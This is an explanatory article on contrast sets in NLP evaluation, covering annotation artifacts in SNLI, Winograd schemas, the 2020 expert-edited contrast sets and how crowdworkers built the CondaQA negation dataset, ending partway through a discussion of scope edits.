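# Contrast sets made by small crowdworker edits that change the answer

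## Shortcuts in test sets and the idea of a contrast set

A contrast set is a test item and slightly changed versions of it, most of which have a different correct answer. Researchers use these sets to check whether a language model's answer depends on the words that decide the question or on something else in the text that happens to accompany the right answer. In *CONDAQA*, Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022) paid online workers to write the changed versions and used the results to build a reading test about negation.

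In a reading-comprehension test, a model is given a passage and has to use it to answer a question. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is a simple example, with more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a stretch of text from the article. The questions were written by crowdworkers, who are paid by the task to write or label data through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

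CondaQA has 14,182 questions, nearly all of which are answered "yes", "no" or "don't know". One passage is about red palm oil, which is deep red when unprocessed because it contains a lot of carotene. The question, slightly shortened, is whether a shopper who wants carotene should go by the oil's colour and ignore slogans such as "minimally processed". The gold answer, the one the test's makers count as correct, is yes.

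The "un-" in "unprocessed" is a negation cue, meaning a word, prefix or phrase that expresses negation. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) sorts CondaQA's cues into single words ("not", "never"), affixes (the "in-" in "incorrect") and longer phrases ("a lack of", "instead of"). Ravichander and colleagues counted 219 different cues, including verbs ("avoid"), nouns ("absence"), prepositions ("without") and conjunctions ("neither"). Of the cues in the test portion, 75 never occur in the training portion. A model that has only learned to recognize "not" will miss most of these different cues.

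### How a model can score well without doing the task

Dataset makers usually collect items in one large batch and split them into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which researchers use to measure its accuracy. The test items are new to the model, but the same writers produced both sets, following the same instructions and working from the same kind of source text, so any quirk in the data ends up in both.

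The best-documented case is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). Each item pairs a premise sentence with a hypothesis sentence, and the model has to say whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open ("neutral"). To make the pairs, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed about 2,500 crowdworkers photo captions without the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced 550,152 training pairs, 10,000 development pairs and 10,000 test pairs. Four more workers independently labelled each test pair, and a label became the gold answer if at least three of the five people, counting the original writer, chose it. About 98% of the pairs checked this way received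 a gold answer.

The gold answers are mostly sound, but there is a problem with what the workers wrote. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier to guess the answer from the hypothesis alone, with the premise hidden. It got 67.0% right on the SNLI test set, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer, even though the task is to judge how the two sentences relate. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran much the same experiment at the same time with a neural network, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, and got 69.0%.

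Gururangan and colleagues called the patterns behind this result "annotation artifacts", which are accidental regularities in a dataset that let a model guess the gold answer without doing the task. Many are single words, such as "sleeping", "tv" and "cat", which almost never appear in SNLI entailment examples (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*) but often appear in contradictions. Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of 108 uses of "sleeping" were in contradictions, as were 84% of 49 uses of "cat" and all 52 uses of "Nobody". Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, later found 1,747 uses of "sleeping" across 133,629 training pairs, 84% of them in contradictions.

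These shortcuts come from how workers wrote the captions. A worker who needs a false caption quickly for a photo of people doing something can write that they are asleep, which is false for nearly any activity. The photos came from Flickr, which has a lot of dogs, and an easy false caption for a dog is one that mentions a cat instead. The instructions probably contributed too. Their worked example was a caption about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the true alternative, puppies running "to catch a stick" as the possible one, and pets on a couch as the false one. In the finished data, "outdoors" is a strong sign of entailment, purpose clauses are a sign of the neutral answer, and Proebsting and Poliak found that 81% of the uses of "couch" are in contradictions. Neutral hypotheses also tend to be longer than entailed ones. The median neutral hypothesis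 has 9 tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of the entailed ones have 7 or fewer.

Bowman and colleagues give an example that pairs a premise about a man inspecting a uniform with the hypothesis "The man is sleeping". A model that labels any hypothesis about sleeping a contradiction gets this pair right without using the premise. The same rule would fail if the premise described a man lying in a hammock with his eyes shut. But hardly anyone wrote such a pair for the training set or the test set, so the test score stays high.

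The existence of a shortcut does not prove that a full model, which sees both sentences, uses it. Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into "Easy" items, which their premise-blind classifier had got right, and "Hard" items, which it had got wrong. Three strong models of the day scored much higher on the Easy items (92% to 94%) than on the Hard ones (69% to 73%). Their Hard scores were still well above the roughly one third expected from guessing, even though the wording of the hypothesis in those items is unhelpful or misleading, so the models were evidently getting some information from the premise.

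Other evidence is mixed. *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2019) found that the telltale words were less strongly linked to contradiction in an ordinary SNLI model's predictions than in the data, which suggests that they might not affect such a model very much. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) suggests the opposite. In one prediction of contradiction, "sleeping" had extremely high importance to the model, while other words that the answer needed counted for little. Replacing "pets" with "people" in that hypothesis, for example, would make neutral a possible answer. In *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner, Merrill and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI one word at a time, with everything else left blank. Words with a strong statistical tie to an answer raised the model's probability for that answer by 8 to 15 percentage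 points, compared with words that had a weak tie. They concede that one-word inputs are very unnatural. It seems safe to say that models of that period used the artifacts, and that nobody had a good estimate of how much of the score came from them.

Collecting more data does not help, and *Competency Problems* contains a short derivation of why. Take a task with two labels, 1 and 0, and a word that in unbiased language would go with each of them half the time. Now suppose that whoever collects the examples rejects those that pair the word with label 0, each with probability *r*. For every example with label 1 that gets in, only 1 − *r* examples with label 0 do. Among the examples that contain the word, the share with label 1 is therefore

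1 / (2 − *r*).

With *r* = 0 this is one half, as it should be. With *r* = 0.5 it is two thirds, and with *r* = 1 the word always goes with label 1. The number of examples does not occur in the formula. A bigger dataset from the same biased process has the same lopsided share, only with less noise around it. (People do not literally write captions by rejection, of course. The model is a rough stand-in for the outcome of their habits.)

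Replacing the crowdworkers with language models does not help either, at least without filtering. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral the original SNLI instructions. Classifiers given only the resulting hypotheses were right 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on the human-written ones. GPT-4's equivalent of the sleeping man was "swimming in a pool", which appeared in more than 10,000 of its contradictions.

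Reading-comprehension tests have this problem to varying degrees. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained models that saw only the passage or only the question. On 14 of the 20 tasks in the bAbI test, a model that never saw the question got more than half the answers right. SQuAD had less of this problem. DROP tests counting and arithmetic over paragraphs. Its most common answer to questions that begin "How many" is 2, and its questions about the order of events tend to follow the order of the paragraph.

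### Minimal pairs and Winograd schemas

The idea behind contrast sets is older than the problem of shortcuts in test sets. To find out whether a difference between two sounds matters in a language, linguists look for a minimal pair, two words that differ in that one sound and in meaning. The English words "sip" and "zip" differ only in their first sound, so that sound must account for the difference in meaning, and English speakers must be treating *s* and *z* as different sounds.

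Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, applied the same device to testing machines in 2012. They wanted an alternative to the Turing test that a program could not pass with evasive small talk. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two and contain a pronoun that could refer to either of two things. In one pair, the first sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", and the program has to say what is too big. The second sentence replaces "big" with "small", which changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The name honours Terry Winograd, who in 1972 published an example about town councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it.

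The swap is there to defeat shortcuts. Both halves of a pair have the same word order and the same nouns but different answers, so a program can't get both right by exploiting word order or choosing whichever noun comes first. Levesque and colleagues also saw that a shortcut can still solve a carelessly written pair. In their example "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", with "carcinogenic" as the other word, a program can ignore the rest of the sentence and use the fact that women get pregnant and pills do not. A sentence about a race car that zooms past a school bus because it was going so fast has a milder form of the same defect, since race cars and speed often appear together in any large body of text.

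A program entered in the challenge sees only one sentence from each pair, picked at random. The pairing keeps programs from scoring well on the whole test by favoring one kind of answer, but seeing one sentence doesn't show whether a program can follow the change between the two. Later researchers gave both sentences to the same model and compared its answers. The original challenge did not last as a test, because language models scored above 90% on it in 2019.

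### The definition of a contrast set

Gardner and colleagues named and defined the contrast set. They picture test items as points on a plane, each with its correct label, and a winding border between the regions of two labels. If the dataset has gaps because nobody wrote items of certain kinds, a straight line may separate all the points it contains. A model that has learned this line does well on the test but is wrong about the border. Filling every gap is impossible, but one can label several points close to a single test point and check whether the model gets them right.

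In the definition, a decision boundary is a way of dividing up a whole space of possible inputs among labels. Gardner and colleagues represent it as the set of all points with their labels, {(*x*, *y*)}, where *x* is an input and *y* its correct answer. Most people would picture a boundary as the line between regions; the set of labelled points contains the same information, and it still makes sense for text, where there is no line to draw. The boundary they mean is the true one, and a model's own may differ from it. The local decision boundary around an item *x* is then the part of this set that lies within some distance ε of *x*:

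{(*x′*, *y′*) | *d*(*x*, *x′*) < ε}

Here *d* measures how far apart two inputs are. A contrast set is any sample of points from the local decision boundary. Its creators typically choose points with *y′* ≠ *y*, so that the correct answer differs from the original's. If *x* is the trophy sentence, *y* is the trophy. The version with "small" is a nearby *x′*, and its *y′* is the suitcase.

Gardner and colleagues never define the distance *d*. Points on a plane have an ordinary distance between them, but texts have no obvious equivalent. If *d* counts changed words, "too small" and "too Tuesday" are equally close to "too big", and most of the nearby texts are nonsense. An edit that any reader would call slight, such as moving an event from before a war to after it, can also require changes in three or four places to keep the passage consistent. There is formal work on distances between texts,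 but Gardner and colleagues thought it more useful to have an expert write a similar version that differs in a way that matters. The expert then decides both what counts as close and which nearby texts to sample.

Automatic edits are a poor substitute for crowdworkers' edits. A program can paraphrase a sentence by translating it into another language and back, or replace words by rule, but these edits seldom change the answer. To reliably make edits that do change the answer, and label them correctly, a program would usually have to be able to do the task already.

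No one can state a value for ε, because "close" means whatever the editor judged to be close, and that varies a good deal. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, the editors left the passage alone and changed the question. For example, they changed a question about whether Deion Sanders ever won a World Series to ask whether he ever played in one. For IMDb, a set of film reviews, they rewrote phrases throughout the review to turn a negative verdict positive or the reverse. Both count as contrast sets under the definition, but their scores measure performance at different distances from the original examples.

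Gardner and colleagues call contrast sets almost the methodological opposite of adversarial examples, though the two are easy to confuse. An adversarial example is an input edited so that the model's answer changes while the gold answer stays the same. Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), for instance, adds distracting text to passages. A model fails on such an example when its answer changes because of text that should not affect it, but failure on a contrast set usually means that the answer stayed the same after the decisive words changed. Adversarial examples are also defined relative to some model's mistakes, whereas Gardner and colleagues wanted their editors to work without a model at hand so that the edits would not be biased towards one system's weaknesses.

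A set of paraphrases differs from a contrast set because every member has the same gold answer. A program that always answers "yes" gets a perfect score on any set of paraphrases whose answer is yes, but it gets at least one answer wrong on a contrast set that contains both a yes and a no. Paraphrases are still useful for checking that a model doesn't change its answer whenever the wording changes. CondaQA's workers wrote one paraphrase for each passage, along with two edits meant to change the meaning.

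With several versions of the same item, evaluators can also count how often a model gets all of them right, which is a much stricter measure than accuracy on single items. Getting every version right is still weaker evidence than getting one wrong, because nobody can label every similar input.

### The experiment of 2020

Gardner and colleagues tried the method on ten existing datasets. The editors were researchers who knew the datasets well, usually the people who had made them. For most of the datasets, an edit took one to three minutes on average, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand examples. Edits for grammatical parsing took 10 to 15 minutes each, because few sentences allowed the right kind of change and the editor then had to redo part of the grammatical analysis.

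For each dataset, they trained a model that was at or near the best of its time on the original training set, then scored it on the original test set and on the edited items. To check whether the edited items were simply harder, members of the team took the test on four of the datasets, answering at least 100 original items and one edited version of each. Nobody answered items they had made.

| Dataset | Task | Model, original | Model, edited | People, original | People, edited |
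|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic over a paragraph | 79.9 | 54.2 | – | – |
| MC-TACO | How long, how often or in what order things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | – | – |
| UD English | What a prepositional phrase attaches to | 64.7 | 46.0 | – | – |
| NLVR2 | Whether a sentence about two photos is true | 76.4 | 61.1 | – | – |
| ROPES | Applying a described cause to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
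| Quoref | Working out whom a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions from web searches | 86.1 | 71.1 | – | – |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first | 73.2 | 63.3 | – | – |
| IMDb | Whether a film review is positive | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |

The scores are all percentages, but they use different metrics. Five of the datasets use plain accuracy. DROP and Quoref use F1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the gold answer, and the remaining three use stricter or more specialised measures. Gardner and colleagues therefore warn that comparing the size of the drop between rows is risky. The models date from around 2019 and are far weaker than today's, so the table shows the flaws in the tests and models of that time.

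Every model did worse on the edited items. Scores fell most on DROP, from 79.9 to 54.2. They fell from 86.1 to 71.1 on BoolQ and from 93.8 to 84.2 on IMDb. Perhaps the most telling result is that the parser almost never changed its analysis when an edit to the end of a phrase changed which word the phrase belonged to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", for example, the "with" phrase belongs to "talks", but if the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, it belongs to "demanded". The parser's choice between the two seems to have been fixed by the words before the phrase.

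For IMDb, PERSPECTRUM and ROPES, people did about as well on the edited items as on the originals, with drops of 0.4, 1.2 and 3.0 points, so it is hard to blame the models' losses on bad editing. On Quoref, people's scores fell by 6.8 points, from 95.2 to 88.4, while the model's fell by 15.1. Some Quoref edits deliberately made the items harder, for example by changing a question about a person's name to one about the name of that person's father. A fair part of the model's loss on Quoref may therefore reflect harder or noisier items, and the 15.1 points are better read as an upper limit on what the shortcuts explain.

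Nobody ran the human check on DROP or BoolQ. This is a concern for DROP because the editors deliberately added reasoning steps to some questions, which does more than move an item across a boundary. A breakdown of 100 DROP edits partly eases this concern, because the model scored highest, at 67.5, on the 38 edits with added steps. It scored 53.2 where the editor had inverted the meaning of part of a question (changing "shortest" to "longest", for example) and 47.3 where the editor had changed the order of events. Without the added steps, the model's score on DROP would probably have fallen further.

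The edits also did not remove every shortcut. In the 2021 paper, Gardner and colleagues tested each word in the edited versions of BoolQ and IMDb for a statistical tie to one of the answers. Nearly all such ties had gone from BoolQ, but those in IMDb were as strong as before. According to their theory, which relies on some strong assumptions, edits to biased data cancel a word's tie to an answer only if about half of them change the gold answer. The median share of edits that changed the answer, calculated word by word, was 43% for BoolQ and 100% for IMDb, where every edit reversed the verdict. An editor who turns a bad review into a good one will take out words like "fails" and put in words like "perfect". A model that only counts pleasant and unpleasant words could therefore still do quite well on the edited reviews, which may partly explain why the IMDb score fell by less than 10 points.

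Specialists made all of these edits, and Gardner and colleagues advised against using crowdworkers for them. Two years later Matt Gardner, who had led the project, co-wrote CondaQA with two others, and crowdworkers wrote all of its edits.

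## How crowdworkers wrote the passages, questions and answers

Crowdworkers were rewriting test items to change the answers before Gardner and colleagues advised against it. For *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton hired people on Mechanical Turk to rewrite IMDb film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs so that a different label became correct. The researchers mainly wanted training data that would break the correlation between a label and words that happen to appear with it, but the rewritten items can also be used to test models trained on the originals.

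### Rewriting film reviews and SNLI pairs

Workers had to make negative reviews positive and positive reviews negative. The edited text had to fit its new label and stay coherent, and workers had to avoid unnecessary changes. One worker called a scene one of the "wildest" ever in a sports movie instead of one of the "worst", and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another made a rave review negative partly by putting "realistic" in quotation marks and adding "who are they kidding?".

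Even with needless changes banned and the target label fixed, a review has no single smallest edit. Two workers rewrote each review, and Kaushik and colleagues measured the overlap between their edits by dividing the number of places that both had changed by the number that at least one had changed. The overlap averaged 25.5%, and was 41.6% for the shortest reviews and 16.2% for the longest.

The researchers left out the longest fifth of the reviews to keep the job manageable, and sampled 2,500 from the rest, half of them positive. Over four weeks they read every rewritten review and rejected about 2%, either as spam or because the verdict had not changed. Sixty originals had no acceptable rewrite, which left 2,440 pairs of original and rewritten reviews.

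SNLI needed more work because it has three labels. Workers rewrote the hypothesis once for each of the two other labels while keeping the premise, and in a separate task rewrote the premise twice while keeping the hypothesis. Three other workers then judged each new pair. The researchers accepted unanimous judgments and settled the other cases themselves. They kept an original only if all four of its rewrites were valid, which removed about 9% of the data and left 9,064 new pairs. The labels can still be disputed. In one published example, the edited premise has a woman reading something about scissors, and the label is that this contradicts "A woman uses a tool", though "neutral" looks at least as good.

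713 workers took part, and the final data contains edits by 518 of them. Kaushik and colleagues selected US residents who had completed at least 500 tasks and had an approval rate above 97%, and used pilot rounds to improve the instructions. They paid 65 cents for a rewrite, which took four or five minutes, and 15 cents for a check. The whole study cost $10,778.

Models trained only on original reviews were less accurate on the rewritten ones. A support vector machine, a simple classifier that here uses only the words a review contains, fell from 80.0% to 51.0%, about the same as guessing. A small neural network fell from 79.3% to 55.7%. BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of other text, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. When trained on about 19,000 original reviews, BERT got 93.2% on the originals and 88.3% on the rewrites.

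BERT's accuracy fell far more on SNLI. After training on the full set of original pairs, it scored 90.4% on original test pairs, 74.3% on pairs with a rewritten hypothesis and 54.3% on pairs with a rewritten premise. The premise edits are probably harder because they leave the hypothesis unchanged, so any word in it that hints at the old label is still there.

The clearest example is a model that never sees the premise. It scored 69.0% on the originals and 15.4% on the pairs with a rewritten premise, less than half the score expected from guessing. Each hypothesis occurs with three premises, one for each label, and the model gives the same answer all three times, so it is right once. In the 69% of cases where it is right about the original, it is wrong about both rewrites. In the other 31%, it gets one of the two rewrites right, so its expected score on the rewrites is half of 31%, or 15.5%.

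### Experts or crowdworkers

Gardner and colleagues knew of this work but still recommended that a dataset's makers do the editing themselves. They argued that the makers best understand which abilities the dataset is supposed to test, and can best judge whether an edited item still belongs with the rest of the data or has become a different kind of problem. They thought these distinctions were hard to convey to crowdworkers. They also saw little to gain from giving crowdworkers the work, since editing a test set takes a small fraction of the effort of making a dataset.

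For the contrast sets paper, experts rewrote the same 488 test reviews that Kaushik's workers had rewritten, so the two groups of editors can be compared. With the same BERT set-up, the model lost 9.6 points on the experts' versions. The nearest equivalent for the crowdworkers' versions is a loss of 4.9 points after training on 19,000 reviews. Sloppy editing is unlikely to explain the larger drop, because people did well on the experts' versions.

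Experts may have been better at leaving misleading words in place. One of their edits changed a viewer from "extremely tolerant" and "quite sick" by the end to "extremely amused" and "quite happy", but kept the remark that the film got a bad review in the paper. Three experts needed about 70 hours to edit and check 588 reviews, or seven minutes each, not much longer than the crowdworkers took. This comparison covers only one dataset, and its crowdworkers had instructions but no training course.

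Crowdworkers can supply far more edits than experts. In *More Bang for Your Buck*, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) had them rewrite BoolQ's yes-or-no questions. A worker saw a question, its answer and the supporting paragraph, and had to reverse the answer by adding or removing at most four terms in the question. This expanded about 4,000 original questions to 17,000, while the expert-made contrast sets for BoolQ contain 339 edited questions. Each edited question cost 20 cents, and the researchers estimate that a new question typically costs about 60 cents.

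The two collections also differ in character. Khashabi's workers kept editing until a trained model had low confidence in the correct answer, which is the kind of help that Gardner and colleagues ruled out. Khashabi and colleagues themselves describe the expert edits as departing from the patterns common in large crowdsourced collections. (Khashabi worked on both projects.)

Whether training can make crowdworkers write better items is a question for an experiment, and Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, ran one. They randomly assigned workers to four ways of writing multiple-choice questions about a passage:

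- One group just wrote questions.
- Another also had to explain the reasoning behind each question.
- A third took a tutorial and then went through three practice rounds, with experts grading the work after each round, sending feedback and keeping the best 80% of the writers.
- The last group had much the same programme, but after the first practice round promoted crowdworkers took over the grading.

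Each group produced about 1,500 questions for the final comparison. To measure difficulty, the researchers compared people's scores with those of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on questions where all the human judges agreed on the answer. People scored 13.9 points higher than RoBERTa when experts had given the feedback, 9.7 points higher when crowdworkers had given it, and 7.0 points higher when there was no training. Explanations did not help, and about 48% of a sample of them were copies or near-copies of one another.

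Expert feedback also seems to have reduced shortcuts. A model that saw the passage and the answer options but not the question correctly answered 52.0% of the expert-trained group's questions and 69.9% of the untrained group's. Crowdworkers were probably less useful as teachers because they agreed much less about what makes a good question. Agreement between grades was 0.65 for the experts and 0.33 for the crowdworkers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

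Each question from the expert-trained group cost $4.23, including the experts' time and the discarded practice work, compared with $1.75 for the untrained group. The experiment can't separate the effect of teaching workers from the effect of selecting them, because only about a fifth of those who finished the tutorial reached the final round. It also provides only indirect evidence for training editors, since the workers wrote new questions rather than editing passages. *CORE* (2022), which included a study of workers editing sentence pairs to fit a new label, notes that complex tasks often need substantial training but leaves such training out of its scope.

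Language models are now a third option for writing the edits. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human rewrites of sexist and hateful posts with rewrites by three models, including the ChatGPT of the time. The human rewrites were more useful as training data, largely because the automatic ones often changed too little to make the new label true. Those models are far weaker than today's, so the result is a poor guide to what a current model could do.

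### From a Wikipedia passage to twelve answers

For CondaQA, Ravichander and colleagues selected and trained crowdworkers. In a single paid task, each worker edited a passage, wrote the questions and answered them. This was more work than the 2020 editors did, because those editors started from finished test items.

The passages came from a July 2021 copy of the English Wikipedia. The researchers extended lists of negation cues from earlier linguistic work and extracted passages that contained a cue. Workers began each task by choosing one of ten such passages of roughly equal length, so they could avoid texts that they did not understand or could not sensibly edit. It is hard, for example, to reverse the negation in a passage about Gödel's incompleteness theorems. CondaQA therefore probably has a smaller share of these difficult passages than Wikipedia does.

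The worker then made three new versions of the passage by editing the sentence with the negation, which was highlighted. The paraphrase edit reworded the sentence but kept its meaning, the scope edit changed what was negated, and the affirmative edit undid the negation. The highlighted sentence averages about 28 words and the passage about 130, so most of the text could stay the same. If an edit was inconsistent with something elsewhere in the passage, the worker had to change that too.

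Crowdworkers then wrote at least three questions about what the negated statement in the original passage implies. According to one passage, bloodletting by opening a vein, or venesection, was "then unknown in Rome" before the physician Galen promoted it. The question is whether doctors in Rome would regularly have performed it. The passage does not answer this directly, so a reader has to add that doctors do not regularly perform a procedure they don't know about.

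Ravichander and colleagues wanted questions of this type because a model can often answer a question about a stated fact by matching words. On average, 52% of the words in a CondaQA question appear in the passage, compared with 63% in SQuAD and 72% in Quoref. The instructions also told workers to try to write questions whose answers would differ between versions of the passage. A worker could write a new question each time or adjust an earlier one so that its answer changed.

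Finally, the worker answered every question four times, once for the original passage and once for each edited version, so three questions produced twelve answers. An answer could be "yes", "no", "don't know", or text taken from the question or the passage. In a sample task, the passage mentions a lack of female doctors as one reason Aboriginal women in Australia may miss cervical screening. The worker asks whether a general practitioner is more likely to be male or female, and the answer is a word from the question.

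### Recruitment, pay and feedback

Workers had to pass a test on the instructions to get this work. Ravichander and colleagues ran the test on Crowdaq, a platform that lets researchers build an exam and offer it to workers on Mechanical Turk (*Easy, Reproducible and Quality-Controlled Data Collection with Crowdaq*, 2020). The test had twelve multiple-choice questions, and workers needed more than 70% to pass, which meant at least nine correct answers. The tutorial was optional.

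CondaQA had 36 contributors, while Kaushik's data includes edits from 518 people. CondaQA paid $8 per task, and tasks took less than half an hour on average, so workers earned more than $16 an hour, compared with about $8 an hour for Kaushik's workers on the reviews. CondaQA also paid bonuses of $10 to $15 to especially creative question writers. At one task per passage, the 1,289 passages in the finished CondaQA dataset would have cost about $10,300 before bonuses, platform fees and checking.

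Most of the training happened on the job. After each round of submissions, every worker received personal feedback on what was wrong, why, and what would have been acceptable. Ravichander and colleagues took this practice from Nangia and colleagues but extended it much further, to more than 15 rounds of expert feedback over about seven months. Experts therefore still put a lot of time into the dataset, but they spent it correcting other people's edits.

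### Checking the answers

A worker who writes a question knows the intended answer and may not notice that others would read the question differently. Five verifiers therefore answered every question in the development and test portions. Each of their tasks covered 60 questions on five passages and their edited versions. Verifiers could apparently compare the versions of a passage, which makes it easier for them to spot the edit that changes the answer than for a model that gets one passage at a time. Khashabi and colleagues had anticipated this problem and added a second check in which people answered each edited question on its own.

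To measure how well the verifiers agreed, Ravichander and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. Two people who answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins will agree half the time, so raw agreement of 50% would be worthless. The formula is

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

*P* is the share of pairs of verifiers who gave the same answer, averaged over all questions. Five verifiers form ten pairs, so if four say "yes" and one says "no", six pairs agree and the share for that question is 0.6. *P*ₑ is the share that chance would produce, given how common each answer is. Kappa is 1 if everyone always agrees and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts.

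Kappa was 0.633 for questions with the answers "yes", "no" and "don't know", which make up 97% of the test portion. It was 0.628 where the answer was part of the question (2%) and 0.485 where it was part of the passage (1%). As a rough illustration, if half of all answers were "yes" and half "no", a kappa of 0.633 would mean that two verifiers agreed about 82% of the time. That is decent agreement, but they would still differ on nearly one question in five.

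Ravichander and colleagues kept a question only if at least four of the five verifiers gave the same answer. This removed most of the questions whose answer was "don't know", perhaps because people draw the line between "probably not" and "the passage doesn't settle it" in different places. The researchers therefore went through the questions that their writers had marked "don't know" and put back those they judged to be correct, so the gold answers to these questions rest on the researchers' own reading.

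After this rescue, they discarded 1,160 items from the test portion and 270 from the development portion, where an item is one question asked of one version of a passage. The 700 test passages, with three questions and four versions each, would give 8,400 items, which equals the number kept plus the number discarded. By the same calculation, the development portion began with 1,380 items. The test portion therefore lost about 14% of its items and the development portion about 20%. The training portion did not go through this check, so its gold answers come from the worker who wrote the question.

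There is a reason to keep human verifiers, although a language model would now be cheaper. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports that tests built from nearly identical sentences become easier for language models when a model replaces the human validators. A model that follows the intended label more faithfully than people do will not flag the items where people disagree with that label, which are the items CondaQA's five verifiers were meant to find.

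### The finished dataset and the case for expert editors

The resulting dataset has 14,182 items with 219 different negation cues. Each question appears with up to four versions of its passage, so there were only roughly 3,900 separately written questions before the discards. Unusually, the test set is larger than the training set. Researchers still use the same split, for example in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026).

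| | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 474 | 115 | 700 |
| Items kept | 5,832 | 1,110 | 7,240 |
| Items discarded after checking | – | 270 | 1,160 |
| Different negation cues | 134 | 62 | 171 |
| Cues that do not occur in training | – | 18 | 75 |

Gardner and colleagues had worried that crowdworkers would not understand what a dataset is meant to test. CondaQA's procedure largely addresses this concern, mainly by reducing how much workers had to understand. The researchers had already decided that the subject was negation, which sentence to change and which three changes to make. Workers had to find the wording, and experts corrected them for months. The size of the job also weakens the argument that dataset makers might as well write the edits themselves. CondaQA needed 3,867 edited passages, while the largest of the ten expert-made collections had 994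 edited items.

How good the edits are compared with what experts would have written is still unknown. One could test this by having experts edit some of the same passages and comparing how models do on the two versions, as happened with the film reviews, but Ravichander and colleagues did not. Their verifiers checked the answers but not the edits. If a worker's paraphrase accidentally changed the meaning of a sentence, the verifiers could all agree on the right answer for the new passage, and the faulty paraphrase would stay in the test.

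Gardner and colleagues kept contrast sets out of the training data because a model that trains on such edits may learn new shortcuts from them. Using trained workers does not remove this risk. In CondaQA, the same procedure produced the training and test portions, and 36 people wrote about 36 passages each. If they shared habits in how they edited or what they asked, these habits are probably in both portions, as they were in SNLI. Ravichander and colleagues looked for traces of such habits and found few, but they acknowledge that the dataset may contain artifacts they did not test for.

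## Paraphrase, scope and affirmative edits

CondaQA's workers made three kinds of edits to passages. A paraphrase edit keeps the meaning, so the answer to any question should stay the same. A scope edit keeps the negation cue but changes what it negates, and an affirmative edit makes true something that the original passage denied. Both of these edits should change the answer, at least if the worker has chosen the question well.

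*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* illustrates all three edits with an invented sentence, "He didn't go to the store, but he went to the park." The paraphrase edit is "He went to the park but not the store." The scope edit swaps the two places, so he went to the store but not the park. In the affirmative edit, he went to both. If the question is whether he could have bought milk at the store, the answer is no for the original and the paraphrase, and yes for the other two.

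Paraphrase edits test stability, or whether a model keeps its answer when only the wording changes, while scope and affirmative edits test sensitivity, or whether its answer changes when the meaning does.

Each passage in the released data is labeled as an original or as one of the three edits (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022, *Dataset Card for CondaQA*), so readers can check how closely the workers' edits follow these definitions. Rezaei and Blanco (2024), in *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding*, counted the edited sentences that contain a negation cue. The original CondaQA paper, by Ravichander and colleagues, gives the share of questions whose answer changed.

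| Edit | Intended effect | Edited sentences with a negation cue | Questions whose answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Same meaning in other words | 59.5% | – |
| Scope | Something else is negated | 97.7% | 70.6% |
| Affirmative | Nothing is negated any more | 43.6% | 77.7% |

### Scope in linguistics and in the workers' edits

Linguists use "scope" for the part of a sentence that a negation cue applies to. The scope can differ even when the words are the same. "She didn't quit because of the pay" can mean that she stayed and that the pay was her reason for staying. It can also mean that she did quit, but for some other reason. With *q* for "she quit", the two readings are

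(not *q*) because of the pay

not (*q* because of the pay).

She still works there if the negation covers only the quitting, but she has left if it also covers the reason. A reader who notices the "not" but gets its scope wrong will give the wrong answer to a simple question about her job.

The workers' scope edits are a looser category. Ravichander and colleagues identified five common strategies and published an example of each. The example closest to the linguists' sense of scope comes from a passage about the 2020 coronavirus outbreak, in which selling alcohol, and even carrying it outside one's home, became illegal. In the edited version, carrying alcohol "remained legal", so the "il-" in "illegal" applies only to selling it rather than to both activities.

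It is harder to see a change of scope in an edit to a sentence about early Islamic narrators. The original is "Sunni scholars put trust in narrators such as Aisha, whom Shia reject", with "reject" as the negation cue. The worker simply exchanged "Sunni" and "Shia". The grammar of the sentence is the same as before, and "reject" applies to the same narrators. Writing *T* for "trusts Aisha", the edit replaces

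*T*(Sunni) and not *T*(Shia)

with

*T*(Shia) and not *T*(Sunni).

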